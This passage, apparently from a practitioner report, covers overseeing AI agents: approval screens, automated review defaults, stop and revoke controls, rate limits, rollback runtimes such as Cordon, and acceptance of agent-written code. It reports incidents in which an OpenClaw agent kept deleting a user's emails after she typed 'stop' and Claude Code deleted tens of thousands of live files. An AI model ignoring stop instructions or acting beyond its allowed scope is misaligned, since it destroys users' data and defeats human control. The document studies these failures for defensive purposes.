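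Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which reduced harmful approvals from 55.0% to 32.5%. It is uncertain whether arranging the same facts better reduced them further. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the researchers estimate a further reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance and call the results exploratory.

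Even with only a short description, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. They had been told to review requests and made only 12 decisions, half of them on requests with something wrong. A team leader who sees one bad refund in a hundred has much less reason to stay alert, so the rates in the table probably overstate how well reviewers in a business would do.

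When harmful actions are rare, a better screen can also add more wrong refusals than catches. If the table's rates held for 1,000 requests of which ten were harmful, reviewers using the fourth screen would stop about three more harmful actions than with the first, but would also refuse about 58 more harmless ones. That trade may be good for batch runs and bad for small refunds, depending on how much harm each kind of error does.

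A clearer screen can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. In the first, participants used the agent's normal display, which lists and summarises its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and ten of 12 attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had guessed a child's price it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

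In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between summaries. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process, and a process can look reasonable even when one step contains a mistake.

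The researchers then built a screen organised around requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence, and compared it with the normal display. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new screen, down from 271. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73%. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale rose from 3.6 to 4.8. All these estimates are imprecise because only 12 people took part. Participants also judged completed answers, not actions waiting for approval. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that standard displays of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability".

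Hossain and colleagues found no such overconfidence. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the fourth screen than with the log. The two studies may differ because their screens used different sources of information. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own record, even when that record was wrong. Hossain and colleagues based their screen on a separate record of what the agent had done, and gave no verdict. No study has tested this explanation directly, but it is a good reason not to let an agent assess its own work on the approval screen.

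### A screen for a $900 refund

The retailer could apply these findings to a customer who wants her money back for a sofa. This screen is an invented example:

```
REFUND REQUEST 7716

Suppose a reviewer must decide whether to let an AI agent refund $900 to the card ending 4471 for order 51870, the full price of one sofa. The company's rule is that the warehouse must receive returned furniture before the company refunds it. The reviewer can check the complaint, order, delivery and refund history. There is no record of a return, and company records show that the customer still has the sofa, but the warehouse system last updated at 9:40.

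[Refuse]    [Ask for more information]    [Approve]
```

The screen quotes the rule because a team leader may not remember the policy for furniture. The payment details come from the refund tool, and fixed software describes the refund's effect using the retailer's records, so the agent's account of the case doesn't influence either. The team leader can open each record to check the statement. The missing return gets its own line because a blank space is easy to overlook and the sofa may have arrived after 9:40.

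There is no green tick or recommended answer. The middle button gives the team leader an alternative to guessing. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting the agent's proposals.

A short statement of the effect works less well when the error passes through several steps. In such cases, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with the consequence screen and seven of 30 with the log. For a batch run, the retailer should therefore show how the list of payments was produced, with a count at each stage. If 412 customers bought the recalled kettle and 12 have already received a refund, the list should contain 400 payments. If it contained 460, the finance manager could see from the counts that something had gone wrong and where to look.

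Approval fatigue from high volume is less of a danger at this retailer than in coding, because few of its refunds exceed $200. The rarity of bad requests is a bigger danger. The retailer can measure its reviewers as Anthropic did, by occasionally inserting a fake request that they should refuse and ensuring that no money is paid out if they approve it. If team leaders caught 30 of 50 fake requests, their catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. That is precise enough to judge whether reviews are worth their cost, although reviewers who expect fakes may look harder than they otherwise would. The retailer should use the results to improve the approval screen before blaming reviewers.

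### Who answers for an automated approval

In manual mode, the log shows who approved each action. This makes it easy to find somebody to blame, but the experiment suggests that a recorded approval is poor evidence that the person considered the action. With an automated reviewer, the log may contain no name. For example, if auto mode lets an agent delete another team's files, the user who set the task may never have seen the command.

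Kunsman, the engineer at Gusto, says of his own work with auto mode, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." This is fair for an engineer who chooses the mode, knows the systems and can switch to manual review, but less fair for an employee whose company chose the mode for her. She should answer for the instructions she gave and any block she overrode. Users can clear some of auto mode's blocks by naming the action and specifically what makes it dangerous, and a person who does this has approved the action.

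The vendor is unlikely to accept responsibility for every harmful action the reviewer misses. Anthropic states in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and tells customers not to use it as a substitute for reviewing sensitive operations. The agent's owner should therefore be accountable within the company for relying on the reviewer. She needs to know that the reviewer is on so that she can explain which actions she let it decide, what evidence she had that it could judge them, and why a person didn't see the action that caused the harm.

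That could easily happen, because the default has changed. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for enterprise customers. According to its documentation from November 2026, auto mode is now the default on every plan, including Enterprise, for sessions that a person opens in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. The change came with version 2.1.283, as the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) also reports. Users and companies can still set a different mode, and administrators can turn auto mode off for everybody. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Runs started by a script with no mode set also start in manual mode, and Claude Code then denies any action that needs approval unless the company has arranged for a person or a program to approve it.

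A company that has never discussed automated review may therefore have adopted it through a software update. The owner should record whether she accepts the default, which actions must still go to a person, and who checks a sample of what the reviewer allowed. She should revisit these choices whenever the vendor changes the reviewer, because a test of the April version is weak evidence of how well the November version works.

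## Stopping a running agent and undoing its actions

When nobody approves an agent's actions one by one, a person can still prevent harm by interrupting the agent while it works. Anthropic's February study shows how often Claude Code users interrupted the agent in late 2025 and early 2026, months before Anthropic made auto mode the default.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

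Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. It also mentions other possible reasons, including harder tasks that need more input and default settings that made new users approve each action. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the same study under the heading that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted.

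In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to correct Claude or give it missing technical context (32%). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also interrupted when nothing was wrong, because they had enough help to continue alone (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing the code (7%), or had changed what they wanted (5%).

Claude also stopped itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%), gather test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for missing passwords or other access (12%), or get approval for an action (11%). On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it.

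These data don't show whether the stops came in time. A user who stops a deletion after a thousand files counts the same as one who stops it before the first. The data also leave out cases in which a user should have interrupted but didn't. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into groups, and about a third fall outside the five reasons above. None of those five reasons is that Claude was about to cause damage, though some corrections may have prevented damage.

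The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch, but the longest 0.1% of turns had grown to more than 45 minutes by January. Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene, rather than require a person to approve every action. A company that follows this advice must know that its stop control works and that somebody can use it fast enough.

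### An agent that carried on after "stop"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost hundreds of emails to OpenClaw, an open-source agent, while she was telling it to stop. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. As Yue explained in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for her go-ahead before acting. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to shorten the conversation to make room, and she believes her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

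Willison (2026) describes a screenshot that a user posted of her exchange with her agent. At 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands to clear out her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

The case rests on Yue's own posts. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives the same account, but it is an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents and adds no independent evidence. The screenshot supports Yue's claim that the agent continued after she told it to stop. She attributed the failure to a lost instruction, but also wondered whether she had failed to remove some older instructions telling the agent to be proactive. At least one command referred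 to moving emails to the trash, so some of the emails may have been recoverable.

It is also unclear whether the model received her messages and carried on, or they were still waiting in a queue. According to *Steering queue* in OpenClaw's current documentation, a new message does not interrupt a tool call that is already running. By default, the runtime delivers it after the agent finishes the tool calls from its current turn. If the February version worked the same way, a long deletion command would have run to the end whatever she typed.

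Within days of the incident, OpenClaw (2026) released a version whose runtime recognises more phrases as commands to stop, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The release notes don't mention Yue, but both phrases match her messages. This is an improvement because the runtime can act on these phrases without relying on the model. But it does so only when the message contains nothing else, so "stop deleting my email" might still go to the model as ordinary text.

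A stop button should act on the runtime, and a second control should act on the systems that the agent uses. Neither should depend on the model following instructions. The model may not follow a message to stop, just as it may not follow a refund limit written in the prompt. It also isn't processing anything while a tool call is running, so it can't react to a message until the call ends.

### What a stop has to reach

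Suppose the retailer's refund agent is working through 60 complaints and has started two other agents to help. The on-call engineer notices wrong refunds and presses "Stop". If the button ends only the main agent's current turn, the refund in progress may still go through, the agent may start on the next complaint in the queue, and the two helpers may keep issuing refunds. The button has to stop the pending refund, the queue and all three agents, and disable the credentials they use.

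When someone stops an agent, it is easy to miss the helper agents it has started. According to OpenClaw, its command for redirecting a running agent reaches only the agent in the current session, and the helpers report back to that agent. In February, OpenClaw (2026) also began letting helpers start their own helpers, so the runtime needs to record which agent started which and use that record to stop every helper below the stopped agent.

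Companies need several ways to stop an agent because they do different damage to the work in progress.

| Control | What it does | When to use it | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at a safe point | The runtime finishes the current action, saves the task and starts nothing new | Somebody has doubts, but no harm is under way | The current action still takes effect |
| Redirect | The agent receives a new instruction and continues | The agent has chosen a poor approach | The outcome depends on the model |
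| Halt at once | The runtime kills the current call, clears the queue and ends all helpers | Harm is under way | Half-finished work, and calls whose outcome is unknown |
| Revoke access | Other systems refuse the agent's credentials | The halt fails, or nobody knows where the agent is running | Actions that those systems have already accepted |

Some products already separate queuing a message, redirecting an agent and stopping it. According to *message queue*, Replit's guide to its coding agent, a queued message waits for the current turn to end, "Steer now" moves it into that turn, and "Stop" interrupts the work. OpenClaw has four settings for new messages, and only "interrupt" aborts the active run. An employee who types an urgent correction into the wrong box may think she has stopped the agent when she has only queued a message.

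If a halt interrupts a refund call after the runtime has sent it, the engineer has to check with the payment company whether the money went out before anyone retries the refund. A pause avoids this problem but lets one more action through, so it is a poor choice when each action costs $900.

If agents are sending refunds to the wrong people, the engineer should probably revoke their access to the refund tool before halting them. Revocation works no matter how many agents are running. It may not be instant, because some systems accept an access token until it expires, and it doesn't stop an agent that uses an employee's credentials. The people who repair the damage need their own credentials, or revoking the agents' access will lock them out too.

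The stop control should also report whether it worked. A mid-February version of OpenClaw (2026) changed session reset so that it first ends active runs and clears queued work, and returns an error if a run doesn't stop in time. Without such a report, the engineer may think everything has stopped while a helper agent is still issuing refunds.

A stopped agent must also stay stopped. According to OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026), some interrupted tasks now resume after a restart. This is useful after a server crash, but after a deliberate stop the agent could resume doing harm. The runtime should mark the task as stopped by a person. Under the retailer's authority record, only the owner and the on-call engineer acting together can remove that mark.

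### Limits for harm that is faster than people

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked for 11 repairs, tested on copies, to software that analysed stock-options data. Ten went well, but the last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project, which contained 614 Windows junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but points to another place on the computer, in this case the live files. The cleanup followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files, of which about 7,300 belonged to the test copy.

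Nobody seems to have verified this account. It comes from one post, since removed, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described the file deletion as alleged. But ordinary software can easily delete files at this speed, so the figures still help show what a stop button can do.

Dividing 48,000 files by 103 seconds gives about 466 files a second. If a person had needed ten seconds to notice the problem and press "Stop", about 4,660 files would have gone, even if the button had worked instantly. After a minute, the loss would have been nearly 28,000. At PocketOS, where an agent deleted the company's data in nine seconds, a ten-second reaction would have saved nothing. More generally:

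*loss = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to reach the control + seconds for the stop to work) × cost of each action*

Training and better alerts can shorten the times in brackets, but not to a fraction of a second. An automatic limit caps the loss no matter how quickly anyone reacts. Companies can limit an agent's scope, rate, spending and time, and each limit protects against a different failure.

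A limit on scope would have helped most with the 48,000 files. The delete tool could have blocked any deletion outside the test copy. It would have had to check each file's actual location, because a junction inside the test copy can lead to files outside it through a path that looks permitted.

A limit on the number of deletions is cruder but doesn't require anyone to foresee the junctions. If the developer expected the cleanup to delete 7,300 files, a limit of 8,000 would have stopped it after about 15 seconds. In the worst case, all 8,000 would have been live files, but the other 40,000 would have survived.

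The retailer's daily ceiling of $10,000 limits its losses, but a faulty agent that issued a $200 refund every second would reach it in 50 seconds. If the refund tool also allowed no more than one refund every three minutes, an engineer who took 15 minutes to respond would find about five wrong refunds, or $1,000. That rate would still allow 160 refunds in eight hours, more than the 100 that the agent makes on a normal day, although some customers would wait a little longer at busy times.

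A time limit is useful for agents that get stuck, like the one in the study by Wang and colleagues that kept waiting for a coworker's reply. A limit of ten minutes without progress would have ended that run less than halfway through its 22 minutes. A time limit would not have stopped a deletion that took less than two minutes.

Software outside the model has to enforce all these limits and apply them to the combined total for the whole task. If each agent had its own allowance, an agent could start ten helpers and do ten times the damage. When a task reaches a limit, the runtime should pause it and alert a person instead of only returning an error.

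### What can be put back

Stopping an agent limits further harm. A company can prepare in three ways to deal with what the agent has already done. It can stage changes, holding them in a separate copy or a queue until a person or a check releases them. It can keep records and backups for a rollback. It can also plan compensating actions for effects that a rollback cannot reverse.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly marks 400 orders as returned. If the order system has kept each order's earlier status, the retailer can restore it. The retailer should not restore the whole database from last night's backup, because that would also erase today's orders. Before changing an order back, the retailer should check whether a colleague has already corrected it or the warehouse has acted on it.

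Suppose a retailer's agent emails one customer's home address to another. The retailer can ask the recipient to delete the email, warn the customer whose address it was, and offer her help. These compensating actions may reduce the harm, but they can't undo the disclosure. The retailer could have prevented it only before the email was sent, for instance by holding outgoing messages for ten minutes so that stopping the agent also cancels any still waiting.

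A backup is unreliable if the agent can delete it. The developer who lost 48,218 files used Git, a program that records earlier versions of a project, but kept the only copy of its history on the same computer, so the cleanup destroyed that too. Git could still list thousands of filenames but could not recover their contents. As Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) points out, a local Git repository is not an independent backup. A company should keep at least one copy in an account where the agent's credentials can't delete data, and should test that copy at least once by restoring something from it.

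An agent product's "undo" command can't be relied on to reverse everything the agent does. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi*, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that Claude Code can reverse changes it made with its own file-editing tools, but not files that it deleted, moved or copied with shell commands. The cleanup that caused the damage was the kind of operation this feature doesn't cover.

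### Cordon, a runtime built around rollback

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each tool call is reasonable on its own, but the message may leak the key.

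Cordon intercepts each tool call before it takes effect. It applies local file changes to a separate version of the workspace, called shadow state, where the agent can see them while the real files stay unchanged. It holds messages and other outside actions in an "effect outbox". It also records which results each later step used, so it can trace a Slack message back to the logs it was based on, even if a summary reworded them.

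At the end, Cordon checks the changes, the waiting messages, their origins and the agent's permissions together. If they pass, it copies the changes into the real workspace and releases the messages. If they fail, it discards the shadow state and cancels the messages. If a message needs approval, Cordon holds it for a person.

The researchers tested Cordon on 45 invented tasks that each led to a harmful effect. Without protection, the harm occurred in all 45. Versions of existing defences, such as checks on single tool calls or on outgoing text, prevented it in 14 tasks, detected it too late in five and missed it in 26. Cordon prevented it in all 45. In one task, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than a set threshold allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions before any real file was deleted.

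Cordon could still miss harmful tasks in a company, despite its perfect score on the researchers' own tests. They built those tests around the relationships between steps that Cordon records, and they used one model and one commercial agent product. On two standard sets of ordinary tasks, the agent succeeded about as often with Cordon as without it (90% against 87.5% on one set, and 100% with and without it on the other). When a person approved every risky step, the 45 tasks took 31.35 seconds on average, up from 25.55.

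Chen and colleagues tested rollback on five scripted failures, with 15 trials in total, without using a model. They compared Cordon with three ways of restoring files in Git.

| Method | Median rollback time | Median time for whole recovery | Median file differences left | Trials that could continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
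| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The 4.17 milliseconds cover only the rollback. The whole recovery, which includes the failed step and a check that the task can continue, took longer with Cordon than with Git, because Cordon does much of its bookkeeping before anything goes wrong. A retailer wouldn't notice differences of a tenth of a second. The last two columns are more important. The first two Git methods left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking, and the third failed when the agent had changed a file's permissions.

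Cordon can't recall anything that has left its outbox, including a sent message, a payment, an update to another company's system or an answer the user has already seen. It records these so that people can compensate for them. If a $900 refund to the wrong customer passes Cordon's checks, the money goes out as it would with any other runtime. Cordon also can't undo changes made through tools whose effects it can't observe. It either blocks these tools or records that the agent has gone beyond what Cordon can restore.

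Cordon might have saved the 48,000 files, because it lets a command write only to a temporary copy. But the prototype is for macOS and Linux, and the files were lost through a Windows feature. Cordon also copies the workspace before it runs a command, which would slow every command in a large project.

### Restarting without repeating the fault

A successful rollback doesn't fix what made the agent go wrong. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. If the refund agent has misunderstood the returns policy, restarting it after restoring 400 orders will probably produce the same 400 errors.

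An agent restored from a saved state may also forget what it did after the save. Wang and colleagues warn that such an agent can repeat a payment. Idempotency keys may not prevent this, because the model writes the request again and may change the wording or a value, which can produce a different key. Before a restart, the retailer should give the agent a list of every payment and message that went out, and have the refund tool check each order's balance as usual.

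People shouldn't rely on agents to correct their own mistakes either. In 31% of the failed runs, an agent or a tool detected a problem, but no response removed the error from the agent's state. OpenClaw apologised to Yue and promised to follow a new rule in future, but this didn't restore the emails it had already deleted.

### A stop-and-restore drill

The retailer can test its controls before it needs them. The drill below is invented. It uses a copy of the order system, a fake payment company and a fake mail server, and the agent's credentials work nowhere else, because a test can do real damage. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that one developer lost real files while testing such controls.

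The testers save the correct state of 1,000 orders, give the agent 60 complaints and let it start two helpers. At a time the on-call engineer doesn't know, they replace the model with a script that refunds $45 on a wrong order every three seconds and ignores every message. This shows whether the stop works even when the model doesn't follow instructions. The engineer has to notice the problem, stop the agents, revoke their access and restore the orders, while another employee keeps entering genuine orders.

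| What the testers measure | Target |
|---|---|
| Time from the first wrong refund to an alert | Under 1 minute |
| Time from the alert to the stop command, including at night | Under 5 minutes |
| Refunds accepted after the stop command | At most one, already in progress |
| Queued complaints or helpers still running a minute later | None |
| Calls that succeed with the revoked credentials | None |
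| Tasks that resume by themselves after a server restart | None |
| Time to restore the orders | Under 1 hour |
| Orders that are still wrong, and genuine orders lost in the restore | None |
| Wrong payments and messages with no compensating action planned | None |
| Refunds repeated after the restart | None |

The testers should run the drill once with the automatic limits off and once with them on. If the engineer needs the full six minutes to stop the agents, the script will make about 120 refunds without limits, at a cost of $5,400. With a limit of one refund every three minutes, it will make two or three, costing at most $135. If the loss is the same in both runs, the limit isn't working.

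A company should repeat the drill when it gives the agent a new tool, lets it start helpers or installs a new version of the runtime, because any of these changes can create something the old stop control doesn't reach. People should take turns playing the engineer, because the person who wrote the instructions is the least likely to notice that they are unclear.

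## Accepting the finished work

An agent usually finishes its task without anyone having to stop it, and somebody must then decide whether to accept the result. A company can make that decision about a software change before it does any harm, because the change doesn't affect customers until it goes live. But an agent that handles refunds has already paid them by the time someone signs off the day's cases, so that person can only correct the errors she finds and keep the agent from repeating them.

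### Criteria, evidence and a recorded decision

Suppose the retailer asks a coding agent to change its refund tool so that customers can receive refunds in several payments. Before the agent starts, the head of customer service and an engineer write down what the finished tool must do. If they wait to do this until they have seen the result, they may accept whatever the tool does as what they wanted.

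They also need evidence that doesn't come only from the agent. The agent can write tests and report that its code passes them, but if it misunderstood the task, its tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. The person who accepts the change must be able to judge this evidence, have time to look at it, and be free to refuse. The retailer then records her decision, as in this invented example:

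| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work | Change 812 to the refund tool |
| Criteria agreed before the work began | Refunds on an order never exceed its price; a $100 charge and a $100 refund leave a balance of zero; a repeated request pays only once |
| Evidence from the agent | 46 tests, all passed |
| Other evidence | 12 tests written by an engineer; a trial on 500 past orders whose balances the finance department had confirmed |
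| Not checked | Orders in foreign currencies |
| Decision | Accepted for orders in dollars only |
| Accepted by | Priya, payments engineer, after 50 minutes |

An agent's final report is weak evidence on its own. In 72% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the log contained something that contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The researchers judge that three remedies would have addressed most of the failures, although they didn't try them: having independent reviewers read this unused evidence, fixing the requirements at the start, and checking the facts afresh.

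In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter ended the work, and the runtime then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The researchers found this by searching the logs. Someone who read only the answer might never have noticed.

### Defects that pass the checks

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people judge finished code. Thirty-six participants each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and contained a silent defect, an error that the checks didn't detect, in the other two. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but the researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and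 question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result (39%) and missed the other 43. In 34 of those misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

In one task, the code had to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The researchers traced how far participants got towards a check of this kind:

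| What participants did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check. Few did nothing, but in 23 tasks they made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code. In five tasks, their own test showed the defect, but they misread the result.

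Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have caught the missed defects. Skill probably mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

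After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, they fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. More of their checks addressed the requirements and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. Practice may explain some of this improvement. A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 figure comes from just six people.

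The 39% is a poor estimate of what professional engineers would achieve. The participants were 19 to 35 years old, most rated themselves as intermediate programmers, and the tasks resembled course exercises. Nothing depended on the code, and one participant said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. The share of defects fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so other defects could have produced a very different total. Engineers who know their company's product may do better, but they may also have to read changes much longer than one function, and they have less reason to expect a defect than participants who met one in every third task.

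The finding about confidence is more useful to a company because it suggests that "I'm confident it works" is weak grounds for accepting the work. It is better to ask the person what she tested and what result would have made her reject it.

### Passing tests in place of reading

Experienced developers also rely on automatic checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at work, nearly all of them several times a week. Many treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. One said he had the agent run test cases they had agreed on and show him the results, because bad results were easier to spot than bad code.

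Another developer went further, arguing that nobody would need to read the code at all if people reviewed the test cases and took full responsibility for them. The company could treat the code as a black box and have the agent rewrite it whenever the requirements changed. A person can read 50 test cases more easily than 5,000 lines of code, but this approach depends on the tests covering everything that matters, including what the code must never do. In the silent-defect experiment, all the silent defects passed the supplied checks.

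Tests are especially weak evidence when the agent can change them. For the refund tool, Priya could keep her 12 tests where the agent can neither see nor edit them. She should still read the part of the code that sends money, because a test can only detect a fault that somebody thought of.

The developers had other shortcuts. They judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it, and skimmed the results for anything odd. They also trusted the agent more when they didn't know the subject. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and felt safer when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

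One developer, however, read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues made decisions that relied on him knowing exactly how the code worked. Developers said this kind of reading is hard to keep up because they understand code less well when they haven't written it, and because each time they ask the agent for a correction, they have to review everything again in case it changed something else.

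Dhanorkar and colleagues work at Microsoft, as did 12 of the 17 developers they interviewed. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. The interviews show how skilled users justify their shortcuts, but not how common the shortcuts are or how many defects they let through.

### More changes than people can read

Programmers usually submit new work as a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Ten months later, the company had nearly doubled its output per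 developer and was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
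| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. The fall in comments doesn't prove that reviews became careless, since a reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to say. But the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. She seems to have reached the limit of what she could examine closely.

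The effect on quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss service failures, code that is hard to maintain and unnoticed defects. The measures also don't show which earlier change a fix repaired.

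Despite the shortage of reviewers, people did not review AI-written work more leniently. When the researchers compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review. They attracted about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. Review declined across the company because people were submitting more changes of every kind. The company was unusual in having no limit on spending for AI tools and a public target that rewarded volume.

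Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI involvement, much as they had in early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the study weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little stake in the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

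A company that wants more output from agents should therefore also plan for more reviewing time. He et al. advise setting targets for how many changes people review and how closely, and deciding in advance which changes can go through without a person. Otherwise, which changes get reviewed, and how closely, will depend on the length of the queue.

### Who should accept

The person who asked for the work, an independent reviewer or a qualified professional can accept it, and each knows different things.

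| Who accepts | What she brings | What can go wrong | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | She knows what she wanted and why | She may lack the skill to judge the work, and she wants it finished | Drafts and changes that are easy to reverse |
| Independent reviewer | She knows the subject and didn't direct the agent | She may not know what the requester meant, or may have too many reviews waiting | Code and other work that colleagues or customers depend on |
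| Professional signatory | She has a qualification and duties that come with her signature | She may sign what somebody else prepared without checking it | Work that a law or a profession requires a qualified person to certify |

Participants in the silent-defect experiment had requested the work and directed the agent themselves, which may have made it harder for them to see what it had overlooked. Adding a second reviewer doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because she may assume that the requester has already checked the work.

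GitHub, a widely used service for storing and reviewing software, has a coding agent called Copilot that can write a change and open a pull request. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a project requires approvals, the person who asked Copilot for the change can approve it, but her approval doesn't count towards the required number. Somebody else must approve the change before it can merge.

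GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that, since September, a project can let Copilot's automated review count as a required approval in place of a person's. The option is off by default, and without it GitHub treats Copilot's review as a comment. If anyone adds to the change after Copilot approves it, the approval lapses. A company that turns the option on should test whether Copilot can approve a change that Copilot wrote. If it can, the approval rule may no longer ensure that a second person is involved.

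The project that develops the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, holds the person who submits a change fully responsible for any AI-generated code in it. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. According to the project's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add this line, because only a human can legally give the certification. The person submitting the change must review all AI-generated code, check that it complies with the licence and add her own sign-off. The project also asks contributors to name the AI tool in a separate "Assisted-by" line.

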